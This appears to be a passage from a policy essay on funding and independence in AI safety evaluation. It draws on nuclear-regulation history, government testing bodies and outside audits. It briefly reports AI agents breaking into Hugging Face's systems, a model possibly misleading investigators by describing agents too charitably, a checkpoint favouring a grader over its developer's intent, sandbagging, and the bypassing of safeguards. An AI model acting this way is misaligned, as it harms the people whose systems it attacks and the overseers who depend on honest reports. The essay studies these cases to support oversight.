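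The programmes recovered in less than three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed lower for longer, and private funders replaced only part of the loss. The missing papers were disproportionately ones that would have appeared in leading journals and been highly cited, while the additional patents tended to be less influential and were more likely to belong to a company. Over 40% of the company-owned patents went to a firm that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

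Babina and colleagues think the source of the money matters as well as the amount, because a shortage alone would have reduced patents along with everything else. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to use and publish their results, whereas companies negotiate for control. In one contract with a New York medical school, the company owned the results and could treat all information about them as confidential. A biologist might accept those terms in return for a new laboratory, but similar terms would let an AI developer suppress the findings of someone testing its models for dangerous behaviour.

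The study has some weaknesses as a guide to AI. It counts only papers in PubMed, a biomedical database. The overall fall in papers is no longer statistically significant when the team allows for shared shocks within a department or funding programme, although the falls in basic, highly cited and leading-journal papers remain significant. The 29% rise in private money is significant only by a lenient standard, and that category includes money from nonprofits, which may not want control. The cuts it examined were at least twice as deep as the one the House wants for NSF.

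The loss of public funding is especially worrying for AI research. A heart researcher who loses a federal grant can seek money from many companies, but much of the private money for AI research comes from the technology companies that outside researchers are supposed to examine.

### What $500 million means to each side

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so its costs were close to $21 billion. If the government moved $500 million from NSF's research account to OpenAI, the money would cover about 2.4% of that quarter's costs.

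| Compared with | Size | $500 million is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's costs in one quarter | $20.9 billion | 2.4% |
| NSF's research account for a year | $7.2 billion | 7% |
| Planned annual budget of the UK's AISI | About $80 million | 6 times as much |
| Launch funding of AVERI, the auditing nonprofit | $7.5 million | 67 times as much |

The first two rows understate the contrast because they compare a quarter with a year. At the same rate of spending, OpenAI's costs for a full year would be about $84 billion. The $500 million transfer would be 0.6% of that, enough to cover a little over two days.

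Public money could matter more to OpenAI if the government reserved it for safety research, since a safety team's budget is only a fraction of the company's. But a company can easily shift money between budgets. If OpenAI had already planned to spend $500 million on that research, it could take the public money and use its own to train another model. An agency would have to show that it was buying work the company would not have done anyway.

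NSF could not absorb its side of the transfer so easily. Agencies find it hard to cancel grants they have already promised, so the cut would fall mainly on new ones. If half of the research account were already committed, a 7% cut to the account would mean 14% less for new awards. The cut would most affect young researchers applying for their first grant.

If a $500 million cut fell evenly across NSF, most of it would come from subjects such as chemistry, oceans and astronomy, so scrutiny of AI would lose much less than the full amount. But while $500 million is too little to change a developer's plans, losing it could seriously harm a public science agency, and a tiny part of it would transform the organisations that audit developers.

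### Who will be able to audit in ten years

A new donor can replace a lost grant within months, but training the researchers it would have supported takes years. Someone who leads an audit in 2036 after a five-year doctorate and five years of experience would need to start that doctorate about now. If training one doctoral student costs $500,000, the $500 million in the example would pay for 1,000 of them. Even 50 of them would be a noticeable addition to the few hundred full-time staff at today's specialist nonprofits and government institutes.

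Companies were drawing AI researchers out of universities long before the current cuts. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhD graduates in North America went to industry and about 41% to academia. By 2022, around 71% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024*. Higher pay and better access to computing are likely reasons, and restoring NSF's budget would not remove either.

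Funding cuts can add to the movement of researchers out of universities. In Babina and colleagues' data, about half of the researchers worked at a university in an average year, and a cut reduced the chance of working at one by around 30%, which would leave it at roughly 35%. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2022), who found that even a delay in renewing a medical grant prompted students, postdocs and staff to look for jobs elsewhere.

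It is less clear that researchers who leave universities end up at large companies. Babina and colleagues found that affected researchers became more likely to start or join new businesses overall, but less likely to join young high-tech ones. They found no consistent effect on jobs at older, established firms. Their evidence supports the claim that cuts drive researchers out of universities, but doesn't show that they go to frontier developers.

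Funding seems to influence which company researchers join. Among privately funded researchers who later joined one of about 500 companies that sponsor university research, 20% went to the company that had sponsored their own work. A developer that pays for doctoral students may therefore be recruiting as well as supporting research, though some of those students would have joined it anyway because they already worked on subjects relevant to its business.

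People who join a developer can later move into independent scrutiny, as AVERI's founder did after leaving OpenAI, and an auditor who has worked inside a company knows where to look. But former employees may still have shares or close friends at the company, and a profession made up almost entirely of them would struggle to find auditors without a conflict of interest. Universities are the main place to train people who have never worked for a developer.

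Audits also need experts from outside computer science. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes biologists, and judging whether a chatbot harms lonely users takes psychologists. Both usually train on grants unrelated to AI, so a count of AI safety grants leaves out some of the funding that scrutiny depends on.

### Whether anyone else would pay

Critics of the fourth premise can reply, largely correctly, that most science grants never paid for scrutiny of AI. In 2023, for example, NSF announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, under a programme that Coefficient Giving helped to fund. That is about 0.15% of NSF's research account for one year. A 7% cut spread evenly across that account would take less than $800,000 from a round of that size. Other NSF grants support related work on security and robustness, so the share is higher than 0.15%, but that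 estimate would have to be far too low for scrutiny to be a major part of the budget.

A sum this small is also easier for philanthropists to replace. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million on a single call for technical AI safety research in 2025, and its recent gift to Epoch AI was twice the size of NSF's 2023 round. If public funding for safety research disappeared, donors like this could probably keep the best existing teams going, though with more emphasis on the risks the donors care about.

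Donors could not replace public funding for science as a whole. The House's proposed cut to NSF is $1.75 billion a year, more than forty times the 2025 funding call. The premise that outside researchers lose when public money moves is therefore too strong for today's evaluators, several of whom rely mainly on donations, but it is much more convincing for the universities that train future evaluators.

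Governments can also use private funding to justify further cuts. In 2004 the US government cut its defence research agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One of its stated reasons, according to Babina and colleagues, was that companies were giving universities more money.

Frontier developers pay for some outside safety work. In 2023 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, launched an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund run by AISI for outside alignment research. These sums are useful to a university group but tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends $7.5 million in less than an hour. The developers' far larger gifts of computing credits, such as those to the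 Genesis Mission, are mostly for science in general.

The Alignment Project limits OpenAI's influence because AISI picks the recipients and the money also comes from the British government and several other donors. A researcher who publishes an unwelcome result therefore has less to fear from any single donor. But developers already want answers about alignment, and they may be less willing to contribute to a pooled fund for investigating their own safety failures.

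## The government as both partner and examiner

Governments also test AI models themselves. The argument's fifth premise is that a government that has invested in frontier developers examines them less closely.

### How a patron becomes lenient

Suppose an energy ministry has given 40,000 scientists access to one developer's model, which the minister has praised in speeches. Government testers then find that a persistent user can get the model to help attack power stations. Nobody at the ministry wants a dangerous product, but the warning could still come out late and in mild language.

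The minister's reputation is now tied to the developer's, and each new endorsement makes a later bad finding more embarrassing. A harsh report would make people ask why the ministry chose this model, so officials have a reason to request another round of tests before releasing the report.

The ministry also relies on the model. Withdrawing it would interrupt thousands of projects, and moving them to a competitor's model could take months. The more work depends on the model, the worse a fault has to be before withdrawal seems worth the trouble.

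Career interests can also affect government testers' independence. Like outside evaluators, they may hope to work for a developer one day, and their promotion inside the government may depend on the officials who run the partnership.

If the government has presented AI as a national project or a race with another country, everyone can see how a delay sets that effort back. The accident that a delay might prevent is uncertain, and if it never happens, nobody gets credit for preventing it.

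Leniency is hard to recognise from outside, because a favourable report may mean that the product is safe. Useful signs include how much funding the examiners get, whether they can publish unwelcome results, and what happens to the people who produce them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress told it to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The AEC also funded research on reactor safety, mostly at laboratories that it owned but contracted universities or companies to run.

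The agency that later took over nuclear regulation sponsored an official history of the period, Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992). Walker had full access to the records and control over his conclusions.

The Atomic Energy Commission had far more money to develop civilian reactors than to regulate them. In 1969, regulation received $9 million, or 3.8%, of the $239 million for both, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Regulation's share had grown to 14% by 1974, but the number of plants that utilities were running, building or planning had also grown, from 104 to 247.

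### Radiation estimates at Livermore

In 1963 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) started a programme at its Livermore laboratory in California to study how radioactive fallout affects health. John Gofman, a physician and chemist, ran it, and Arthur Tamplin led one of its groups.

Their conflict with the AEC began in 1969 with a paper in which Tamplin examined another scientist's claim that fallout from bomb tests had killed very large numbers of infants and fetuses. He concluded that the claimed number was at least a hundred times too high, but that fallout might still have caused as many as 8,000 fetal and 4,000 infant deaths. John Totter, who directed the AEC's biology division, welcomed the criticism but thought Tamplin's own estimate was wrong. He suggested publishing the estimate separately in a technical journal, where the public would have been less likely to read it, but Tamplin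 refused.

Later that year Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the average dose that the rules allowed, 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases annually. They wanted the limit cut at least tenfold. An AEC commissioner estimated that all existing and planned plants would cause less than one case a year.

Much of this gap arose because Gofman and Tamplin estimated the harm from the radiation that the rules permitted, while the commissioner estimated the harm from what plants actually released. AEC staff also objected that the pair had extrapolated from high doses, despite strong signs that the same amount of radiation did less damage if it was spread over a long time.

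The AEC's commissioners decided not to restrict what Gofman and Tamplin published, but a Livermore manager pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper. In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. Gofman had lost two of 12 and did not consider that a reprisal. The AEC and the laboratory blamed budget cuts and the low priority of Tamplin's work. Walker finds this explanation unconvincing and concludes that the cut to Tamplin's group was retaliation, although it is unclear whether the commissioners voted for it or officials arranged it informally.

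Walker also criticizes Gofman and Tamplin, who in his view alarmed the public with implausible estimates and contributed more rhetoric than substance. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, argues that the dispute significantly affected how scientists worldwide assess cancer risk. The two sides never agreed on what had happened, and the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* refers readers to conflicting accounts by Gofman and Totter.

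The AEC's own regulatory staff had started work on stricter limits before the controversy and wanted a larger cut than the tenfold one Gofman and Tamplin first requested. The commissioners agreed to numerical targets early in 1970 but dropped them when the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC objected. In June 1971 the AEC proposed targets that would in effect cut permitted public exposure a hundredfold. Walker attributes the change partly to pressure from critics and partly to fear that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first.

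This complicates the fifth premise. Some of the government's examiners were stricter than its best-known critics, but they did not make the final decision, and their proposal was delayed by more than a year.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot even after the nuclear chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within about a minute, or the fuel may start to melt. By the late 1960s American utilities were ordering much larger reactors, but nobody had tested an emergency system in a working reactor.

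The AEC planned to run the tests in 1971, but by early 1970 it expected them to start only in late 1974. Walker gives several reasons for the delay that had nothing to do with protecting the industry, including a badly managed contractor and a redesign of the test reactor. Money was also short. When the AEC requested more for safety research, the White House budget office asked why costs should keep rising when the agency was licensing so many reactors that it had judged safe. The office was treating the AEC's earlier approvals as a reason not to fund more research that could check them. The agency was also eager to develop a new type of reactor, which took a growing part of the safety research budget.

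*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes what happened next from a point of view sympathetic to the critics. In late 1970 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. Steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it could cool the core. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the result did not match the predictions of computer programs of the kind the AEC relied on to judge real reactors.

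In June 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim safety rules that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet. Experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory had shown fuel rods swelling and bursting at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum the rules allowed. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments the same month, and Oak Ridge's director of nuclear safety research wrote that his staff were "astounded".

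The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the rules, and national hearings began in January 1972. They showed that many of the AEC's own experts had doubts:

- Morris Rosen, a senior member of the regulatory staff, had warned before the rules came out that the computer programs were not reliable enough for licensing decisions. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972.
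- Philip Rittenhouse, whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had cancelled, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns.
- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for a contractor, testified that the AEC had made his laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Haire later lost that job and received another.

Officials denied that Haire's move was a reprisal, and Rosen said he had to consider his own move a promotion. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development and its safety research, admitted that his office edited reports but said it did so to keep out speculation. The AEC's chairman had also asked the Oak Ridge witnesses to speak without reservation. But an AEC lawyer accidentally gave the critics a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

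Spending records also support the critics. Primack and von Hippel cite reporting in *Science* that the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress provided for reactor safety research between 1965 and 1968.

The AEC issued its final rules in December 1973, after the hearings had produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The changes were small but important, so the critics had found real weaknesses but had not persuaded the agency that its whole approach was wrong.

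### The 1974 split

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave energy research and development to one new agency and nuclear safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Concern about conflicts of interest was only part of the reason. During the energy crisis, President Nixon had wanted a single agency to help make the country self-sufficient in energy. The Senate Committee on Government Operations described separating promotion from regulation, a response to growing criticism, as an "additional purpose".

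The committee thought a separate regulator would not be enough. It objected that the original bill would have left the regulator dependent on the development agency's staff, or on contractors, for safety research. The committee wanted the regulator to have its own research managers and full access to the development agency's laboratories. Under the committee's plan, the regulator's operating budget for 1975 would be $125.4 million, compared with $54.4 million for the AEC's regulatory division the year before. Of the new total, $53 million was for safety research, which the AEC's development side had managed.

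### CAISSI and the White House

The Trump administration has renamed CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government test models before release and study them afterwards. By that month, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

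CAISI can inform the rest of the government and suggest improvements that companies can choose to make. It cannot stop a release, although bills in Congress would give the government that power. The Commerce Secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, joint research and best practice, so the same small office examines the companies and manages the government's relationship with them.

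In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

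On 8 November the Associated Press published a more worrying account, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House arrangement was informal. The centre had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. One director had lasted a few days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

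The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. It pointed to President Trump's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised that the United States would continue to lead in AI.

Kratsios also wrote the White House report that recommends that science agencies work more closely with industry. If he also supervises the examiners, he will be responsible for both promoting and checking the developers, somewhat as the AEC's commissioners were. Cairncross has a different interest because, as national cyber director, he needs to know which models can break into computer systems. Neither news report describes the White House changing a finding.

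Wang (2026) reports in *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The story concerns census data, and the effect on AI testing is unclear.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News. That is equal to 0.2% of the $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. The comparison is rough, because Genesis covers many subjects and some of its money will be spread over several years. But even in 1969, regulation got 3.8% of the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian reactor budget.

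Some evidence points the other way. The administration wants to more than double the centre's budget in 2027, and supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. OpenAI has also called for more funding for the centre. Confident developers may welcome a credible examiner, or prefer a federal office they know to stricter regulators elsewhere.

If the fifth premise is true, we would expect the low budget and the halt in publication, but disorganisation could also explain them, since an office that keeps losing its directors may struggle to publish anything. A better test would be whether the centre resumes publishing and includes results that embarrass a company whose models the government uses.

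### What a partner can see

An examiner with no relationship to a developer may be independent but learn very little, because a company has to trust testers before it gives them an unreleased model. According to NIST, developers often give CAISSI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do without first defeating its protections. CAISSI can also test in classified settings and bring in weapons and intelligence experts, which few universities could do.

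Partnership may also give the government leverage. A government that plans to use a model can insist on fixes before buying it, and a developer that wants the government's business has a reason to cooperate.

The AEC's history partly supports this argument. The agency paid for the Idaho tests and the Oak Ridge experiments, and without them its critics would have had much less evidence. Problems arose later, when the office responsible for developing reactors could edit the reports and cancel the work.

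The British government is trying to be both partner and examiner. In 2025 it signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover the use of AI in public services and cooperation with AISI. When it announced the Anthropic agreement, it also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed the scope of its work, saying that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for these changes.

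AISI has nevertheless published unflattering results. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and reported that known techniques could get past its safeguards. AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. It would probably have withheld these findings if it only wanted to please its partners.

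These results support the case for partnership, but they were fairly easy to publish. A weakness that every company shares puts none of them at a disadvantage, and developers admit that safeguards can fail. It would be harder for AISI to publicly report, just before a major release or a government purchase, that one partner's model was much more dangerous than its rivals'. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so the developer could then refuse to share its next model.

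Publication standards could make it easier to notice when an examiner stops sharing information. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an article in which Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and methods of their tests, withholding only sensitive details, such as information that could help someone build a weapon. The United States belongs to the same international network of institutes, but CAISSI's recent silence falls well short of that standard.

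### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Atomic Energy Commission is only one agency, and people remember it partly because its conflicts became public. Its history shows that a government can weaken its own safety research to protect a technology it promotes, but not how often this happens.

The AEC's research funding also differed in that it stayed largely inside government-owned laboratories. In 1969 the AEC employed about 7,200 people directly and about 125,000 through contractors. The agency could therefore end an experiment or shrink a critic's group almost at will. No American agency has that much control over the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, because frontier developers do not depend on public funds.

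The AEC's treatment of its critics is therefore a poor guide to what could happen to safety researchers inside a frontier developer, who would worry mainly about their employer. It is a better guide for people who still depend on public budgets, such as CAISI's staff, scientists at the national laboratories and academics with federal grants. An agency that had built its plans around a developer's model could cut their funding, much as the AEC cut Oak Ridge's.

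The developers' financial independence also leaves the government with less power as an examiner. Utilities needed a licence from the AEC to build and run a reactor. A developer needs no federal licence to release a model, and it can decide whether to let CAISI see the model first. Government testers may go easy on a developer for fear of losing access, even if they have no wish to protect the company.

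Licensing also let the AEC's critics demand a public hearing on a new reactor and cross-examine officials. The threat of a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act forced the agency to release internal memos. Nobody can demand a hearing before a company releases a frontier model, so outsiders would have fewer ways to find out if CAISSI became too lenient.

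## Access to models and computing power

Frontier developers have a strong claim to public research money because they already have the newest models, the computers that run them and much of the expertise. If an agency wants to know why a model has started to cheat on its tasks, the developer's staff can examine earlier versions of the model, read the training data, change the training and run it again. A university team can usually do little more than query the finished model. If so, funding the university produces weaker safety research, however independent the researchers are.

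In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that some of the behaviour behind the incident had become more common during the run, and that training had reinforced it. OpenAI then began changing its training to correct this. No outside group could have reviewed the training run or made those changes.

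But the argument doesn't distinguish between the different needs of safety researchers. They may need compute to train models, compute to test them, or access to the parts and versions of a model that a developer keeps private. They can buy compute from many suppliers, but they can get access to a private model only if the developer consents or a law requires it.

### Compute for training

Some safety questions are about training itself, so researchers can answer them only by training a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving material on dangerous biology out of training makes a model harder to adapt to give weapons advice. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) from scratch, with and without that material. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them what had been left out, though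 they could still use such information if a user supplied it.

By a rough calculation, one run of that size takes 16,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and would cost about $50,000 at $3 an hour. Training a frontier model costs far more. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated the cost of compute for training two 2023 models at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A run on the scale of GPT-4 would use nearly a year of the UK AI Security Institute's planned budget.

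Few safety studies need to train a large model from scratch, and many need only to adjust an existing one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public service for customising models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They found a similar but weaker effect in an open model that anyone can download, so other researchers could look for the cause without asking a company for access.

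Small and open models provide weaker evidence about frontier models, because a behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. But they allow outsiders to study how a behaviour develops. For example, Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, releases its data sets and publishes versions of some models from several stages of training, as well as the finished models.

### Compute for testing

Testing one model costs much less than training it, but costs rise quickly when researchers study a large group of AI agents working for days. Three outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, mostly to read through records. At that rate, a year of funding from a standard medical research grant, $250,000, would last less than four days.

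Public money could cover such a bill, since anyone can buy time on a released model. But the investigators also needed things an ordinary customer may not be able to buy. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. It also switched off filters that had blocked their work on cybersecurity material, which they called crucial.

### Private models and training records

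The case for funding developers is much stronger when a study depends on a model's inner workings, its training records or an unreleased version. For example, evaluators may suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training the model on a single correct demonstration reliably revealed the hidden ability, while changing the prompt did not.

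Apollo Research wants outsiders to inspect training runs as well as finished models, because a model might learn to hide a dangerous tendency before its release. It proposes three levels of access: intermediate versions of the model, then the training data and records, then the developer's own decisions about how to respond to warning signs.

Apollo has already worked at the first level. According to the newsletter MINT Research, Apollo studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version followed the automated grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Tests of the late version alone would not have shown this change.

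Public products can also lag behind the models a company uses internally. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos points out that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with an internal model the company describes as significantly more capable than its public one.

There are still reasons for outsiders to do some of the research. Apollo argues that developers' alignment work during model development is already rushed and short of resources, and that outsiders cannot check a reassuring conclusion if the evidence stays private. An outside team can also compare several companies, though each company would have to give it access.

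### Meta's 2020 election studies

A company can limit research by controlling access, even if it neither pays the researchers nor edits their papers. The best-documented example is the research that academics conducted with Meta on Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 US election.

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 academics. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. The team registered its plans in advance. The academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. But Meta's employees handled the raw data and ran the analyses, partly to protect users' privacy.

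In three experiments, the team changed what thousands of consenting users saw for about three months around the election. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. Others stopped seeing reshared posts, or saw about a third less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation. A fourth study, which covered 208 million users, found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. *Science* and *Nature* published the four papers in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

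Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations. He described the research as independent "by permission". The academics depended on Meta's staff, who knew what data existed and how the company's systems worked, to find out what they could ask.

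The 63 temporary measures that Meta introduced against harmful content during the studies illustrate his point. Academics who do not know about such a measure cannot ask for data on its effects. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if a developer honored its contract with the evaluator but never mentioned a more capable internal model.

### Terms of use and safe harbor

Researchers can use an ordinary account without negotiating access, but they must accept the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures. A researcher who tests whether criminals could bypass them therefore risks losing the account and possibly being sued.

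*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. The second is a technical safe harbor, which protects those researchers from having their accounts suspended. Developers cannot easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same request, so the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers.

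Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted such protection. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. He said ordinary software security has rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but AI has no equivalent. A flaw in one developer's model can affect every company that builds on it, so it is unclear who needs to know.

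A safe harbor would cost the public very little and would make it less risky to test released products, but it would not help researchers who need access to an unreleased model.

### AVERI's test of a Google model

Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret so that the developer cannot train a model on them. The developer does not want to hand over the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to copy it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protects both the questions and the weights. The auditing nonprofit AVERI tried it out in the summer of 2026.

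The method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint and approve the code, then the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on. In principle, nobody can spy on the process unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude or the software has a flaw.

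AVERI used the enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, with previously unused questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights. The evaluation covered one model and was not an audit of Google DeepMind as a company.

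AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts model credits from Google DeepMind and five other companies. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the enclave software, has long-term funding from Coefficient Giving, and its early supporters include Google, Microsoft and Meta.

AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score, as MINT Research notes. The public account of the method is a joint document, and 15 of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. It does acknowledge the method's weaknesses. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model's software from open components, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Google's services also verified the enclave's signature, so the company being tested supplied part of the proof that the test was secure.

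Neither Google nor AVERI has reported any change to Gemini as a result. The pilot's main contribution was to show that the method works with a commercial model, since a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the British institute had used an obsolete model and five questions. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden. The method could be particularly useful to governments, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions among the likely users. An intelligence agency, for example, could test a model without showing the developer its questions.

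The enclave protects secrets but does not give the evaluator a right of access. Google agreed to the test, and AVERI saw the model's answers, not its inner workings.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR got much deeper access to OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. Their public report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their access in detail.

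OpenAI did not pay the outside researchers, but it gave them $400,000 in model credits. They read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had restricted access to that model and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

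The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. An agency deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume its work would probably have wanted answers to all three.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and often described the agents' behaviour too charitably. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

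OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over a hundred. Its comments also led the team to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. As a safeguard, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions apart from those noted in the text. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

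These terms were better than those for an earlier test of GPT-5, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, but worse than those for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which the companies had no right to approve. An organisation's independence can therefore vary considerably from one project to the next, depending on what it can negotiate.

The investigation led OpenAI to share more evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 records that its staff had selected. After the team pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much fuller set. It is less clear whether the findings changed the company's conduct. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the assessment with informing the company's analysis. OpenAI also announced tighter isolation of its models and more monitoring, but did not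 attribute any of these measures to the investigators.

In the comments on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's future access and free tokens depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought it was much better than having only the company's account. Both can be right, since the public learned more than it would have from OpenAI's own report, but OpenAI had set most of the limits on the investigation.

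### When credits end or a model changes

A team that loses its free credits can keep using a model if it can pay for it, but not if the supplier withdraws the model. A post on Google's developer forum describes how one software project ran its 12 standard prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google was about to retire, and two possible replacements (*Benchmark*). An app can use any replacement that does the job, but a safety study may be about one particular model. Suppose a team spends two years measuring whether a chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it, and the company replaces the model after nine months. The researchers can no longer tell whether a later change in users came from longer exposure or from the new model. Other researchers also can't repeat the first nine months of the study without the old model.

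Social media researchers have already lost a tool in this way. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many academics and journalists had used to follow how posts spread. Meta offered a replacement but set stricter rules about who could use it.

To protect against changes to a model, a team needs either the supplier's promise to keep the old version available or an open model it can store itself.

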